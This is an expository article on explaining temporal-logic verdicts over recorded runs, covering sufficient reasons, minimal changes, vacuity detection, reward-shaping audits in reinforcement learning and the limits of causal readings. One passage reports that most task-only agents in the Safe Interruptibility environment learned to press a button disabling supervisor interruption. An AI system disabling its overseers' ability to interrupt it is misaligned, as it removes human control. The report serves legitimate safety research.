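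This bad run fails formula A, G¬(f∧w), for a single sufficient reason, {f₁, w₁}. The minimal changes are {f₁} and {w₁}, because either slowing down or drying the floor at step 1 would have made the run good. Flipping w₁ produces [f][f][ ][ ], the good run that the engineer recorded.

The explanation of why that good run satisfies A is longer. A requires that at every step the robot is not driving fast or the floor is not wet, so a sufficient reason must include one of these absences for each step. At steps 0 and 1 only w is absent, while at steps 2 and 3 both f and w are absent and either will do. This gives four sufficient reasons with four facts each, such as {¬w₀, ¬w₁, ¬f₂, ¬f₃}. They consist entirely of non-events, which is normal for a prohibition but can also be a sign that the rule had no effect in that run.

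These explanations are relative to a formula, and a wrong formula has sufficient reasons too. B, ¬(F f ∧ F w), forbids fast driving and a wet floor in the same run, even at different steps. On the bad run it has the additional sufficient reason {f₀, w₁}, in which fast driving on a dry floor contributes to the violation. An engineer who sees this may realise that B is too strict. The error in D, ¬X(f∧w), is harder to notice because D has the same sufficient reason as A on the bad run. But on the good run, D's only sufficient reason is {¬w₁}, which shows that D depends only on step 1.

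### Two steps of a delivery agent

The main example in Fionda and colleagues' paper is a delivery agent with the rule

φ = G(req → F deliver) ∧ G(low → X charge)

The formula φ requires the agent to eventually answer every request with a delivery, and to charge at the next step whenever its battery is low. In the run [req][req, low], there is a request at both steps, the battery is low at the last step, and the agent neither delivers nor charges. The run violates φ for three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

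| Sufficient reason | Why it guarantees a violation |
|---|---|
| {low₁} | The battery is low at the last step, and there is no next step at which to charge. |
| {req₁, ¬deliver₁} | There is a request at the last step and no delivery at that step. |
| {req₀, ¬deliver₀, ¬deliver₁} | There is a request at the first step and no delivery at either step. |

Three of the run's eight facts (¬low₀, ¬charge₀ and ¬charge₁) appear in none of the reasons. The agent's failure to charge at steps 0 and 1 therefore does not affect the verdict.

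To reverse the verdict, a change has to break all three reasons. Only flipping low₁ breaks the first, so every minimal change includes low₁. Flipping ¬deliver₁ breaks both of the others. A change that doesn't flip ¬deliver₁ has to flip req₁ to break the second reason, and either req₀ or ¬deliver₀ to break the third.

| Minimal change | Resulting run |
|---|---|
| {low₁, ¬deliver₁} | [req][req, deliver] |
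| {low₁, req₀, req₁} | [ ][ ] |
| {low₁, req₁, ¬deliver₀} | [req, deliver][ ] |

Each of these runs satisfies φ. The first change flips two facts and the others flip three, but each is minimal because making only part of it would not satisfy φ.

This way of deriving changes from reasons works for every formula and run. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. Fionda and colleagues show that every minimal change is a minimal hitting set of all the sufficient reasons, and that every sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of all the minimal changes. For example, {req₁, ¬deliver₁} shares ¬deliver₁ with the first change in the table and req₁ with the other two.

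Every sufficient reason shares at least one fact with every minimal change. If a reason and a change shared no fact, we could make the change while keeping the reason's facts fixed, and the resulting run would both satisfy and violate the formula. Conversely, any set of facts that overlaps every minimal change fixes the verdict. If it didn't, some run would contain every fact in the set but get the opposite verdict. The facts on which that run differs from the original would include a minimal change that doesn't overlap the set, which is a contradiction.

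### When the recording ends too early

{low₁} is a strange explanation because it leaves out the missing charge, which most people would expect it to mention. When Fionda and colleagues introduce the example informally, they cite a low battery together with no charge at the following step, but the two-step run has no following step. If the run continued for one more step in which nothing happened, {low₁} would no longer be sufficient, because the agent could have charged at step 2. The reason would then be {low₁, ¬charge₂}, which includes the agent's failure to charge.

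If weak next replaces X, {low₁} is no longer a sufficient reason. The two reasons about requests remain, and the minimal changes shrink to {¬deliver₁}, {req₀, req₁} and {req₁, ¬deliver₀}. The choice of operator changes the explanation here but not the verdict, which is still "violated".

The reasons about requests also depend on when the recording ends, though less obviously. Under the formula, a delivery that hasn't happened by then counts as one that never happens, even though the agent might have delivered one step later.

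### Red dots on a hardware trace

Hardware verification engineers had the same problem much earlier. When a model checker finds that a design violates a formula, it returns a counterexample, a run on which the formula fails. *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) describes a feature of IBM's model checker RuleBase PE that marks the relevant values in such a run with red dots. A typical user is checking someone else's design and at first only wants to know when the formula fails and which of its conditions failed. In one example, the formula relates six signals at every step, and the dots mark a failure at cycle 12 of a run that is longer than necessary.

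Beer and colleagues take their definition of a cause from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Under this definition, an event can be a cause even if a backup would have produced the effect without it. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken the bottle. Halpern and Pearl still count Suzy's throw as a cause, roughly because the breakage depends on it when Billy doesn't throw. Similarly, Beer and colleagues mark a value with a dot if flipping it would change the verdict after suitable changes to other values. In a run where a, b and c are all off, flipping one signal alone doesn't change the verdict on G(a∧b∧c), but all three get dots.

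They explain only the first failure, on the grounds that it usually interests the user most. If p is true at steps 0 and 1 and false at steps 2 and 3, G p gets a dot only at step 2. Fionda and colleagues' definitions treat all steps equally, so ¬p₂ and ¬p₃ are each a sufficient reason for the failure, and the only minimal change that makes G p true flips both.

Beer and colleagues also handle the end of a recording differently. They count a formula as false on a finite run only if every possible continuation would violate it. If some continuations satisfy the formula and others don't, its value is "unknown". By this standard, the delivery agent's run contains no failure to explain, because the agent could still satisfy φ by charging and delivering at the next step.

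Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so the tool uses an approximation whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the formula and the length of the run. The approximation can put dots on values that aren't causes under the definition, as it does with a value of b for the formula a U (b U c). Beer and colleagues report that the dots matched users' intuitions and saved them substantial time, but they give no measurements.

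### From single values to sets of values

The IBM method puts dots on the values that matter in a failing run, but the dots don't show how those values combine. Meng's *Revisiting Causality of Violations to LTL Formulae in Counterexamples* gives the example of a traffic light with the rule G(car → F green). A car waits for two steps and the light never turns green. The IBM method, as Meng implemented it, marks the car at step 0 and the missing green at both steps. Turning the light green at step 1 is enough to fix the run, while turning it green at step 0 fixes the run only if no car is waiting at step 1. The dots don't show this difference.

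Meng therefore defines a cause as a set of facts such that flipping all of them makes the formula true, but flipping only some of them does not. The traffic light example has three such sets: {¬green₁}, {car₀, car₁} and {¬green₀, car₁}. Meng and Dalal Alrajeh, who supervised this work, published a version of the approach in 2025. Fionda and colleagues prove that these minimal causes of violation are the same as their own minimal changes, as long as the length of the run is fixed.

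Meng compared the two kinds of cause on 26 faulty specifications and their counterexamples. In 61 of 78 comparisons, every value that the IBM method marked was a complete cause by itself. In 10 of the remaining 17, Meng found that marked values belonged to larger causes. The counterexamples had only two steps on average, so the results give little evidence of how often values combine in long runs.

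In a separate line of work on sufficient reasons, Thomas Ferrère, Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced temporal implicants in 2015. These are partial descriptions of a run that guarantee a formula is true. According to Fionda and colleagues, that work covered infinite runs, and its algorithm computed a single implicant that might contain unnecessary facts. Neither line of work connected sufficient reasons with minimal changes.

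The connection is useful in another of Meng's examples, a pump in a mine. The rule is that the pump must be on one step after the water is high and off one step after there is methane:

G(high → X pump) ∧ G(methane → X ¬pump)

In the run [ ][high][high, methane][high, methane], the pump stays off. Meng gives two causes, {high₁, high₂} and {high₂, ¬pump₂}. Both include the high water level at step 2, which may seem odd because the obvious fault is that the pump was off.

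As expected, two of the three sufficient reasons for the violation combine high water with an idle pump at the next step: {high₁, ¬pump₂} and {high₂, ¬pump₃}. The third is {high₂, methane₂}. Here the fault lies in the rule, which requires the pump to be both on and off one step after high water and methane occur together. Once both occurred at step 2, a violation was unavoidable.

Duality also yields two minimal changes that Meng doesn't list. The first is {¬pump₂, ¬pump₃, methane₂}. Without methane at step 2, running the pump at steps 2 and 3 would have satisfied the rule. An engineer would probably find this more natural than changing the water level. The second is {high₁, ¬pump₃, methane₂}. The algorithm in Meng's report would miss both because it looks for small causes first and then discards every fact they contain, so it can't find a larger cause that shares a fact with a smaller one.

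### How many explanations a real run has

Fionda and colleagues tested their method on six event logs, five from a 2020 competition on business processes and one about patients with sepsis. They used a program to learn rules from each log and express them in Declare, a language of rule templates that translate into LTLf. They then asked why each distinct run satisfied or violated the learned formula, which gave 3,422 problems.

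A program can find one sufficient reason by starting with every fact fixed and freeing them one by one. After each step, a solver looks for a run that agrees with the facts still fixed but gets the opposite verdict. If there is one, the program fixes the fact it just freed again. This takes at most about one solver call per fact. Finding all the explanations takes much longer because there may be so many. With a ten-second limit on computing time, the method found every sufficient reason and minimal change for about 30 per cent of the problems. On average, it took 0.09 seconds to find the first sufficient reason and about one second to find the first minimal change.

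The table gives medians for three of the logs, counting only the problems that the program completed.

| Event log | Problems completed | Sufficient reasons per run | Facts in a sufficient reason | Minimal changes per run | Facts in a minimal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic travel expenses | 81 of 89 | 21 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Travel permits | 312 of 1,478 | 177 | 6 | 51 | 20 |
| Sepsis patients | 220 of 844 | 24 | 6 | 50 | 12 |

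There can easily be 177 sufficient reasons for a travel permit's verdict. Each is short, but the definition doesn't give an order for reading them. There are fewer minimal changes, but one can involve revising 20 facts, which few people would consider small. When the program ran out of time on travel permit problems, it had already found a median of 426 sufficient reasons.

In an artificial example, a run breaks N separate rules, each requiring that if aᵢ happens, bᵢ happens at the next step. There are N sufficient reasons, one for each broken rule, and each has two facts: aᵢ happened and bᵢ didn't follow. Repairing the run means either removing aᵢ or adding bᵢ for each rule, so there are 2ᴺ minimal changes. For N = 12, there are 12 reasons and 4,096 changes. Fionda and colleagues' program listed them all within the time limit. Meng and Alrajeh's tool, which tries sets of increasing size,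 could not find even one change once N exceeded 4. For a reader, the list of 12 reasons is the better explanation here.

### Runs that exist only on paper

A minimal change can be bad advice. Suppose a robot skids and then calls for help at step 3. The only minimal change that makes this run satisfy G¬h ("the robot never calls for help") is {h₃}, which deletes the call.

The definitions also let any unlocked fact take any value, regardless of what the system can do. Meng treats all the values in a run as independent events, arguing that the run is the only information available about the error. In practice, the values are rarely independent. The change {low₁, req₁, ¬deliver₀} makes the agent deliver at the same step as the first request arrives, which may be physically impossible. It also restores the battery without a charge and removes a request that a customer made. The resulting run satisfies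 φ, but no decision by the agent could have produced it.

Sufficient reasons have the opposite problem, because they can include facts that only rule out impossible runs. If the agent always needs at least one step to make a delivery, it could not have delivered at step 0. Then req₀ and ¬deliver₁ guarantee a violation in every possible run, and ¬deliver₀ is superfluous. This information has to come from a model of the system, because a formula and a single recorded run don't contain it. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (2022) uses such a model to compare altered runs with those the system can produce, and *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024) does something similar for systems with real-time clocks.

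## Rules that are satisfied without doing any work

The rule G(request → F grant) requires that every request eventually gets a grant. A run with no requests satisfies it, even if the system can never grant anything. This is called vacuous satisfaction, which means that some part of the formula doesn't affect the result. Here that part is "grant", since the run would still satisfy the rule if we replaced "grant" with something impossible. A rule can hold this way on every recorded run and give no information about how the system handles a request.

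### From hardware verification to recorded runs

A rule of the form "if A then B" holds trivially when A never happens. Hardware engineers first noticed this problem, and in 1997 Beer, Ben-David and two colleagues generalised it to other formulas and named it vacuity. In their experience, quoted by Ball and Kupferman in *Vacuity in Testing*, typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They also found that each such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. These problems were easy to miss because, as Kupferman and Vardi explain in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, model checkers supply a counterexample when a property fails, but most supply no comparable evidence when it holds.

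A part of a formula has no effect if the system still satisfies the formula after any change to that part. Nobody can try every change, but for a part that occurs once it is enough to try the most demanding one. If the part stands under an even number of negations, making it true can only help to satisfy the formula, so the most demanding replacement is "false". Under an odd number of negations, it is "true". The condition in "if A then B" counts as standing under one negation, because the whole means "not A, or B". For the rule about requests, the replacements give two stricter formulas:

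- with "false" for grant, G¬request: there are never any requests;
- with "true" for request, GF grant: at every step, a grant is still to come or happens now.

A run without requests satisfies G¬request, so "grant" plays no role in whether the run satisfies the rule. I'll call checking whether a run satisfies a stronger formula like this the strengthening test. It takes little computation on recorded runs, since a program only has to check a few extra formulas. *LASA* (2025), a system that uses language models to write security properties for chips, relies on the same definition of vacuity.

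### The robot on a dry floor

Formula A, G¬(f∧w), negates the conjunction of f ("driving fast") and w ("on wet floor"). Replacing f with "true" gives G¬w, and replacing w with "true" gives G¬f.

Suppose the robot works in a building where the floor is always dry. A thousand recorded runs satisfy A, but they also satisfy G¬w, so they would satisfy A whatever the robot's speed. The robot may well drive at full speed all day, and it might do the same on a wet floor.

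Ball and Kupferman distinguish two kinds of vacuity, in which a rule is satisfied but part of it has no effect. Vacuity is strong if that part can never have an effect in the system, for example because the robot works only in a carpeted building with no water. Someone should then ask why the rule mentions wet floors. Vacuity is weak if it depends on which runs someone happened to record, and the remedy may be to wet the corridor floor and record more runs. A set of runs can reveal weak vacuity, but telling whether it is also strong requires knowledge of the robot and the building.

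The result also depends on whether we test one run or several together.

| Run | G¬w | G¬f | Part of A that plays no role |
|---|---|---|---|
| [f][f][ ][ ] | true | false | f |
| [ ][w][w][ ] | false | true | w |
| [f][f][w][ ] | false | false | none |

The first two runs are the good ones from the original sample. Each satisfies A vacuously, but a different part of A is idle in each. Ball and Kupferman count a part as idle for a set of runs only if it is idle in every run, so A passes their test on the two runs together. In the third run, the robot slows down before a wet patch, and neither part of A is idle. This still doesn't prove that the robot responds to water, since a robot that slowed down because its battery was low would produce the same run.

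Rules about numerical signals can also be satisfied simply because their condition is never met. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a car that must keep its engine speed above 3,000 for the first 30 seconds if its road speed exceeds 100 at some point in the first 40. Any test drive that never exceeds 100 satisfies this requirement. Engineers often simulate thousands of drives to look for faults, and finding none is less reassuring if most of the drives were slow.

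Part of a formula can also make no difference whatever the system does. In the same paper, a program checked requirements that people had written with a graphical tool, and 5 of the 73 that had passed two earlier checks contained such a part. One required that, at some moment, the speed stays above 100 for the next 30 seconds and, if the speed exceeds 80 at that moment, the engine speed exceeds 4,000 within 20 seconds. The condition about 80 makes no difference because the speed already has to exceed 100. The program took about eleven hours to establish this.

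### Rules mined from event logs

Vacuity is a particular nuisance when an algorithm proposes the rules. *On the relevance of a business constraint to an event log* (Di Ciccio, Maggi and colleagues, 2018) describes a log with 1,000 runs in which someone eats and then measures their glucose, and one run in which someone drinks water and then measures their glucose. "Whenever you eat, you later measure your glucose" and "whenever you drink water, you later measure your glucose" both hold in all 1,001 runs. But the water rule holds vacuously in 1,000 of them, because nobody drinks water in them, so only one run is evidence for it.

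Di Ciccio and colleagues tested three templates of the form "if these tasks occur in order, those tasks follow in order" on a real log from a 2013 competition. For the three templates, their program found 66, 139 and 1,272 rules that held vacuously in every run. The template with the most tasks produced the most such rules, partly because its condition was the hardest to meet. An analyst given all these rules as findings would learn little about how the business worked.

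They also found that the strengthening test can give different results for equivalent formulas. For example, G(a → X(¬a U b)) requires that after every a there is a b before the next a. The same rule can be written in two parts: every a is followed by a b, and after every a, either there is no further a before the next b or there is never another b. The phrase "or there is never another b" is redundant because the first part excludes it, so the test finds an idle part in the longer version on every run, while the shorter version can pass.

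Di Ciccio and colleagues propose a definition of vacuous satisfaction that doesn't depend on how the rule is worded. At each step of a run, they record whether the run so far satisfies the rule, whether later events could change this, and which tasks could come next without breaking the rule for good. The run satisfies the rule vacuously if none of this ever changes. In the rule about glucose, eating creates an obligation and the measurement fulfils it, so both make a difference.

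Under this definition, if we treat each combination of f and w as a task, every run that satisfies A would do so vacuously, even the one in which the robot slows down before the wet patch. This is because, until it is violated, A forbids driving fast on wet floor at every step and allows everything else. For a standing prohibition like A, the strengthening test seems more useful, since it can at least distinguish that robot from one that has never encountered a wet floor.

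### When the formula was part of the training

The robot's runs don't depend on A if someone fitted A to them afterwards. A formula used to train a system is a more plausible explanation of its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This produces a policy, which determines the action to take in each situation. Engineers can use a temporal logic formula to calculate the reward. If the trained policy then satisfies the formula, it doesn't necessarily do so because of the formula.

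Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, argues that this doesn't follow and proposes an audit to find out what role each part of the formula played. The main example is FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. Bacchiani labels two of the squares "act" and "reset" and uses the formula

φ = F goal ∧ G¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

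The last clause means that if the agent enters the act square, it must be on the reset square then or later. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole: one goes through act and later reset, and the other avoids act. Both satisfy φ and earn the same task reward, so a report of only the success rate and reward would not distinguish them.

The strengthening test does. Replacing "reset" with "false" gives

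F goal ∧ G¬hole ∧ G¬act

The path that avoids "act" satisfies this stricter formula, so "reset" played no role in its success. The path through "act" violates the formula, so it had to visit "reset" to succeed.

### The vacuity score and the environmental floor

A policy can take different paths on different occasions, so Bacchiani defines a score for the policy as a whole:

conditional vacuity = share of the policy's successful runs that also satisfy the strengthened formula

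A score of 1 means that the clause under test never matters when the policy succeeds, and 0 means that it always matters. The score counts only successful runs, so a policy that never succeeds has no score. If failed runs counted, a policy could get a low score just by failing often.

A high score may result from the environment rather than the policy. If a wall surrounded the act square, every policy would score 1. Bacchiani therefore calculates an environmental floor, the lowest score that any policy can achieve while satisfying φ with at least a chosen probability. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, since the path through act and reset always succeeds. A policy that avoids act could have taken that path, so its score of 1 is a result of what it learned.

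Model checking has an older version of this idea. In *Finding Environment Guarantees*, Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel look for properties that hold whatever the component under test does. Their example is a traffic light that must eventually turn green if a car trips a sensor. If the sensor never trips because of a mistake in the model of the road, every controller satisfies the rule. But the sensor could also stay off because of a fault in the controller, which never switches it on. A vacuity test gives the same result in both cases, so it can't show where the fault lies. When Chechik and colleagues examined a published model of TCAS II, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, they found that several essential properties held only because the model oversimplified the environment.

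### Three ways of rewarding the same task

Bacchiani trained FrozenLake agents with three reward schemes:

- task-only reward, which ignores φ and pays for the ordinary task;
- sparse reward, which pays at the end of a run if the run satisfies φ;
- shaped reward, which adds a payment at each step for getting closer to satisfying φ.

Each scheme had 50 training runs with different random seeds. Bacchiani compared each policy's vacuity score with the average score of other policies that did about equally well at satisfying φ and earning the task reward. The difference is the policy's excess. A positive excess means the reset requirement was idle more often than in comparable policies.

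The last column below isn't in the paper, but it follows from the averages if each policy always takes the same path and the comparison for each policy includes all the others.

| Reward scheme | Average excess | 95% interval | Successful policies that avoid act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task-only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

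One task-only policy did not satisfy φ and so has no score. The three averages nearly cancel out because each policy is measured against a pool drawn from all three schemes. The sparse policies raise the pool's average, which is part of why shaped reward has a negative excess. Bacchiani concludes that shaping tends to make the reset clause more relevant than in comparable policies, which is true of this pool. The evidence that it does so relative to task-only reward, which ignores φ, is weak, because 24 of 50 is close to 28 of 49 and the intervals overlap.

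The result for sparse reward is clearer. Agents rewarded for satisfying φ avoided the act square more often than agents whose reward was unrelated to φ. This may be because avoiding act is the easier way to satisfy φ by accident early in training, since an agent that enters act must also find reset before it is rewarded. Bacchiani didn't test this explanation, but repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and smaller, a second learning algorithm and different training settings, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to one particular configuration.

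An idle clause can still influence behaviour. A rule that anyone who borrows the car must refill the tank may lead people to stop borrowing the car. They then satisfy the rule vacuously, but it has changed what they do. Some of the sparse agents may have avoided act for a similar reason. Conversely, about 21 of the task-only policies went through act and then reset, so the clause passes the strengthening test on their runs, but it can't have influenced their training because their reward never depended on it.

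### Cases where the reward scheme makes no difference

In Taxi, another standard test, the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. Bacchiani added a clause requiring the taxi to visit a maintenance point if it ever triggers a maintenance warning. All fifteen policies, five seeds per scheme, avoided the warning, so the requirement to visit never applied. Bacchiani attributes this to the environment, but agreement among fifteen policies is weaker evidence for that than an environmental floor of 1, which would show that no successful policy could trigger the warning.

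OfficeWorld, in which an agent delivers coffee and mail to an office, provides two cases. In one, the agent must avoid decorations, and the map has a route around them with no drawback. Every reward scheme produced policies that avoid the decorations, so there is no reason to credit any particular scheme. In the other, the agent may collect the coffee and the mail in either order, and the formula joins the two orders with "or". All the policies satisfied the formula and earned the same reward. Each order went unused in about half of the policies, apparently by chance, since the reward scheme did not predict which order a policy used.

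Sometimes vacuity scores can't be compared because the policies differ in more basic ways. In Safe Interruptibility, a small test environment from a published collection on AI safety, the agent can press a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting it. The formula requires the agent to reach the goal and never press the button. Of the 50 policies trained with task-only reward, 47 pressed it, while none did under either reward based on the formula. This is good evidence, without relying on any theory of vacuity, that rewarding the formula changed the agents' behaviour.

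In a harder grid task, the agent must visit several colours while avoiding walls and bombs. Task-only reward produced no satisfying policy in 28 attempts with one million practice episodes, and sparse reward produced none in 28 attempts with two million. Shaped reward succeeded in all 28 attempts. Sparse and shaped reward used the same formula, so the difference between them came from how the reward guided the agent towards satisfying it.

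### Why retraining with a weaker formula can mislead

These comparisons concern whole reward schemes. Bacchiani proves that deleting a single clause and training again can mislead us about whether that clause shaped the policy. The theorem concerns two formulas, where every run that satisfies the stronger one also satisfies the weaker one. If some policy always satisfies the stronger formula, that policy is optimal for both, under sparse reward and under Bacchiani's shaped reward.

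Under sparse reward, a policy is optimal if it receives the reward on every run. A policy that always satisfies the stronger formula is therefore optimal when the reward depends on that formula. All its runs also satisfy the weaker formula, so it is optimal under that reward too.

With shaped reward, each reward equals the change in a score for how close the run is to satisfying the formula. Over a whole run, these changes add up to the final score minus the initial score. The initial score doesn't depend on the policy, and the final score has one value for all runs that satisfy the formula and a lower value for all runs that don't. The expected total is therefore a constant plus a positive multiple of the probability of satisfying the formula. Shaped reward ranks policies in the same order as sparse reward, so the same policies are optimal.

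In FrozenLake, deleting the reset clause from φ leaves F goal ∧ G¬hole. An agent trained on φ might go through act and reset, while an agent trained on the weaker formula avoids act. Both paths are optimal under both formulas, so the agents may have learned different paths by chance, and the difference doesn't show that the clause sent the first agent to reset.

Such experiments can still be useful despite the theorem, because the weaker formula can have additional optimal policies. A path that enters act and never visits reset satisfies F goal ∧ G¬hole but violates φ. If many agents took such a path after the clause was removed, and none did before, a different choice among policies that are optimal under both formulas could not explain the change. Training with many seeds would also help to separate a systematic difference from chance, though a systematic difference could still come from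 the learning algorithm's tendency to favour some equally good policies over others.

### A survey and a control experiment

Experiments that delete or weaken part of a formula can also fail for simpler reasons. In φ, weakening "act" to "false" and weakening "reset" to "true" both make the last clause always true. The two experiments would train agents on the same formula, so they couldn't show which word mattered. Bacchiani calls this a collision. The formula A has the same problem, since weakening either f or w leaves a formula that every run satisfies.

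To see how common such problems are, Bacchiani examined 173 published specifications for reinforcement learning, which contain 4,526 occurrences of subformulas. The screen flagged 3,482 for collisions and 1,297 because the whole formula depends on them, with some overlap. The remaining 631, or about 14 per cent, passed. This counts against weakening single parts as a routine test. It is less relevant to deleting whole clauses, because an experimenter who deletes the entire reset clause may not care which of its words mattered. The survey involved no training, so it shows how often the experiment would be badly designed, but not how often specifications influence policies.

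To make the experiment valid, Bacchiani used two objectives that no policy could perfectly satisfy together. One required FrozenLake agents to visit the act square, and the other forbade it. Both were achievable and compatible with the same task reward. With 50 seeds for each objective, every agent learned to satisfy its own. The two groups differed in where they spent their time by 0.618 on a standard statistical measure, compared with 0.026 expected from random seeds alone (p = 0.0005).

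Agents can be expected to visit a square when their reward requires it, so this experiment is only a control. It shows that the method can detect an influence when there certainly is one, but it leaves open whether the reset clause influenced the agents trained on φ.

### How much weight the audit can bear

Anyone can check the definitions and the theorem by hand, and neither depends on the experiments. The empirical evidence is narrower, because FrozenLake is the only environment in the paper where equally successful policies use a clause to different degrees depending on the reward scheme. Bacchiani's robustness checks all use that small grid, so they can't show how often the effect occurs elsewhere.

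All the environments are also small enough for a computer to calculate the best policy exactly, which the environmental floor relies on. For a robot with cameras and continuous movement, an engineer could still estimate the vacuity score from sampled runs. The floor would be much harder to estimate, because it concerns every policy the robot could have learned. Bacchiani acknowledges that the exact results would become statistical estimates at that scale.

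### Formulas fitted after the fact

The strengthening test is also easy to apply to a formula that an algorithm learned from labelled runs, since it needs only the runs and the formula. For example, it detects that the power light is irrelevant in G¬(f∧w∧p), because replacing p with "true" gives A, which both good runs still satisfy.

The bad runs violate the original formula, so they also violate any stricter one. A strengthened formula that the good runs satisfy therefore still separates the two groups. It is usually shorter too, so an algorithm that minimises size tends to drop idle parts. Methods that stop early or build formulas from trees and templates lack this safeguard.

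Part of a formula can also be unnecessary for rejecting the bad runs. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) notes that researchers have extended vacuity from formulas that hold to formulas that fail. The test for this replaces the part with whatever makes the formula easiest to satisfy, then checks whether the bad runs still violate it. The decision tree for the robot runs gave ¬F w ∨ (F w ∧ ¬F f). Replacing the second F w with "false" makes a good run fail, so the strengthening test does not flag it. Both bad runs still violate the formula when it is replaced with "true", which shows that it is superfluous. A formula meant to separate good runs from bad ones therefore needs both tests.

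A wrong formula can pass both tests. X¬(f∧w), which concerns only step 1, passes both on the four robot runs, as A does. G¬h, "the robot never calls for help", also passes both on the runs where the robot calls for help after skidding. The tests detect parts that don't affect the formula's verdicts on these runs, and every part of a wrong formula can affect them.

They are more useful when new runs arrive. If the robot satisfies A on its next thousand runs, the engineer can count how many included a wet floor. If only three did, those three are the ones to look at before trusting the robot on a wet floor.

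The environmental floor transfers only if the engineer has a model or simulator of the building, because recorded runs don't show what else the robot could have done. The question of training influence doesn't transfer, because a formula fitted to a finished robot's runs played no part in producing them, even if it happens to match a rule the designers had in mind. For example, an algorithm given the runs of the task-only FrozenLake agents that went through act and reset could well return G(act → F reset), although nobody had trained those agents to follow it.

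## Why a separating formula need not name a cause

A formula may separate good runs from bad ones, with no redundant parts, and still not help an engineer prevent the bad ones, because the pattern it describes may accompany the bad behaviour without causing it. In *Temporal Logic Inference for Classification and Prediction from Data* (2014), Kong, Jones and colleagues presented an algorithm that learns both the structure and the numbers of an STL formula. They wrote that the results indicate "possible causes" of good and bad behaviour. In their example, a car that has to stop before an obstruction will hit it if the car's speed exceeds 15 metres per second within half a second of braking. They propose using such formulas to monitor a running system and tune its design.

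For monitoring, it is enough that the speed predicts the collision, but tuning the design requires that changing the speed would change whether the car collides. The same formula could fit recordings of cars that were going too fast to stop and recordings of cars with worn brakes. A lower speed limit would help in the first case. In the second, a high speed half a second after braking starts is an early sign of bad brakes, and the car may hit the obstruction even under a lower limit.

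### What the algorithm calls a cause

Kong and colleagues look for formulas of the form F(cause → effect). The algorithm first takes the last part of each run, by default the second half, and finds a formula that separates good endings from bad ones. This formula goes in the "effect" position. The algorithm then searches the full runs for a formula to put in the "cause" position, choosing one that keeps misclassifications low and the whole formula short. "Cause" therefore only names a position in the formula, because the algorithm doesn't test whether the pattern there has any influence.

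In one test, 600 simulated cows leave an old pasture. Most reach a new pasture, but some stray onto a neighbour's land through a gap in the fence. With positions in metres and times in minutes, the formula for stray cows is

F[0,12]((G[0,0.65] x ≥ 25 ∧ G[0,8] y < 58.99) → G[8.98,12] y < 47.56)

The corner of the gap was at x = 25 and y = 60, so a farmhand who used the thresholds in the "cause" position would go to almost exactly the right place.

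Taken literally, though, the formula doesn't separate the cows. A cow that walks to the new pasture at y = 80 satisfies it vacuously, because it doesn't meet the condition. Kong and colleagues report no misclassifications, presumably for a version that requires both parts to occur.

The simulated cows also differ from real ones, because the type of run determined both their route and their destination. For a good run, the program steered the cow to a point on the proper exit and then to the new pasture, and it generated the bad runs in a similar way. In a real field, a gap in the fence does let cows out, but we know this from experience with fences, not from the formula.

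The other test concerns an engineered gene network in which the protein tetR represses the production of another protein, RFP. In the learned formula, the "cause" is that tetR stays above a threshold for 340 time units, and the "effect" is that RFP stays below another threshold from 188 to 323 time units. The causal reading is correct here because biologists designed the network this way. But the "cause" period ends after the "effect" period, so the arrow doesn't even mean that one came before the other.

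A third substance, arabinose, controls tetR. Kong and colleagues used runs with different amounts of arabinose but left it out of the data. A network in which arabinose suppressed RFP directly and tetR had no effect could have produced the same recordings and the same formula.

### The step that fails

The inference from a separating formula to a cause seems to go like this:

1. In the recorded runs, the pattern occurs in every bad run and in no good one.
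2. This is not a coincidence, so it will also hold in new runs of the same kind.
3. The pattern comes before the bad outcome.
4. Therefore, preventing the pattern would prevent the bad outcome.

A program can check the first premise, and enough fresh runs can give good support for the second. The third is easy to check if the log records when things went wrong. But even if all three are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises describe what the system does when nobody interferes with it and the conclusion is about what it would do if somebody did. Woodward's account of intervention addresses this gap.

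Suppose the delivery robot carries a cup of water, and a run is bad if the cup spills. In 50 of 100 recorded runs, a faulty software mode makes the robot drive fast on wet floor and loosen its grip on the cup. The loose grip causes a spill every time. The log contains f and w but not the software mode or the grip.

| | Runs with fast driving on wet floor | Spills | Misclassification rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
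| As recorded | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Engineer caps the speed on wet floor | 0 | 50 | 1/2 |
| Engineer disables the faulty mode | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Formula A, G¬(f∧w), predicts spills perfectly. But if the engineer takes it as a diagnosis and caps the robot's speed, there are as many spills as before. All 100 runs now satisfy A, including the 50 bad ones, so A no longer predicts spills.

More recordings wouldn't help. We can write the workings of this robot as three equations, where each variable is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't:

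fast on wet floor = faulty mode
loose grip = faulty mode
spill = loose grip

In a different robot, the speed itself could shake the water out of the cup, so that the last equation is "spill = fast on wet floor". Both robots produce the same logs and labels, however many runs are recorded. They differ only if someone intervenes in the system. Capping the speed replaces the first equation with "fast on wet floor = 0", which prevents all 50 spills in this robot but none in the original one.

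Recording more in the log would help, but it would not always be enough. If the log included the faulty mode as m, G¬m would separate the runs and be shorter than A. But if the mode also turned on a warning light, a formula forbidding the light would fit equally well and have the same size, even though removing the bulb would not save any cups.

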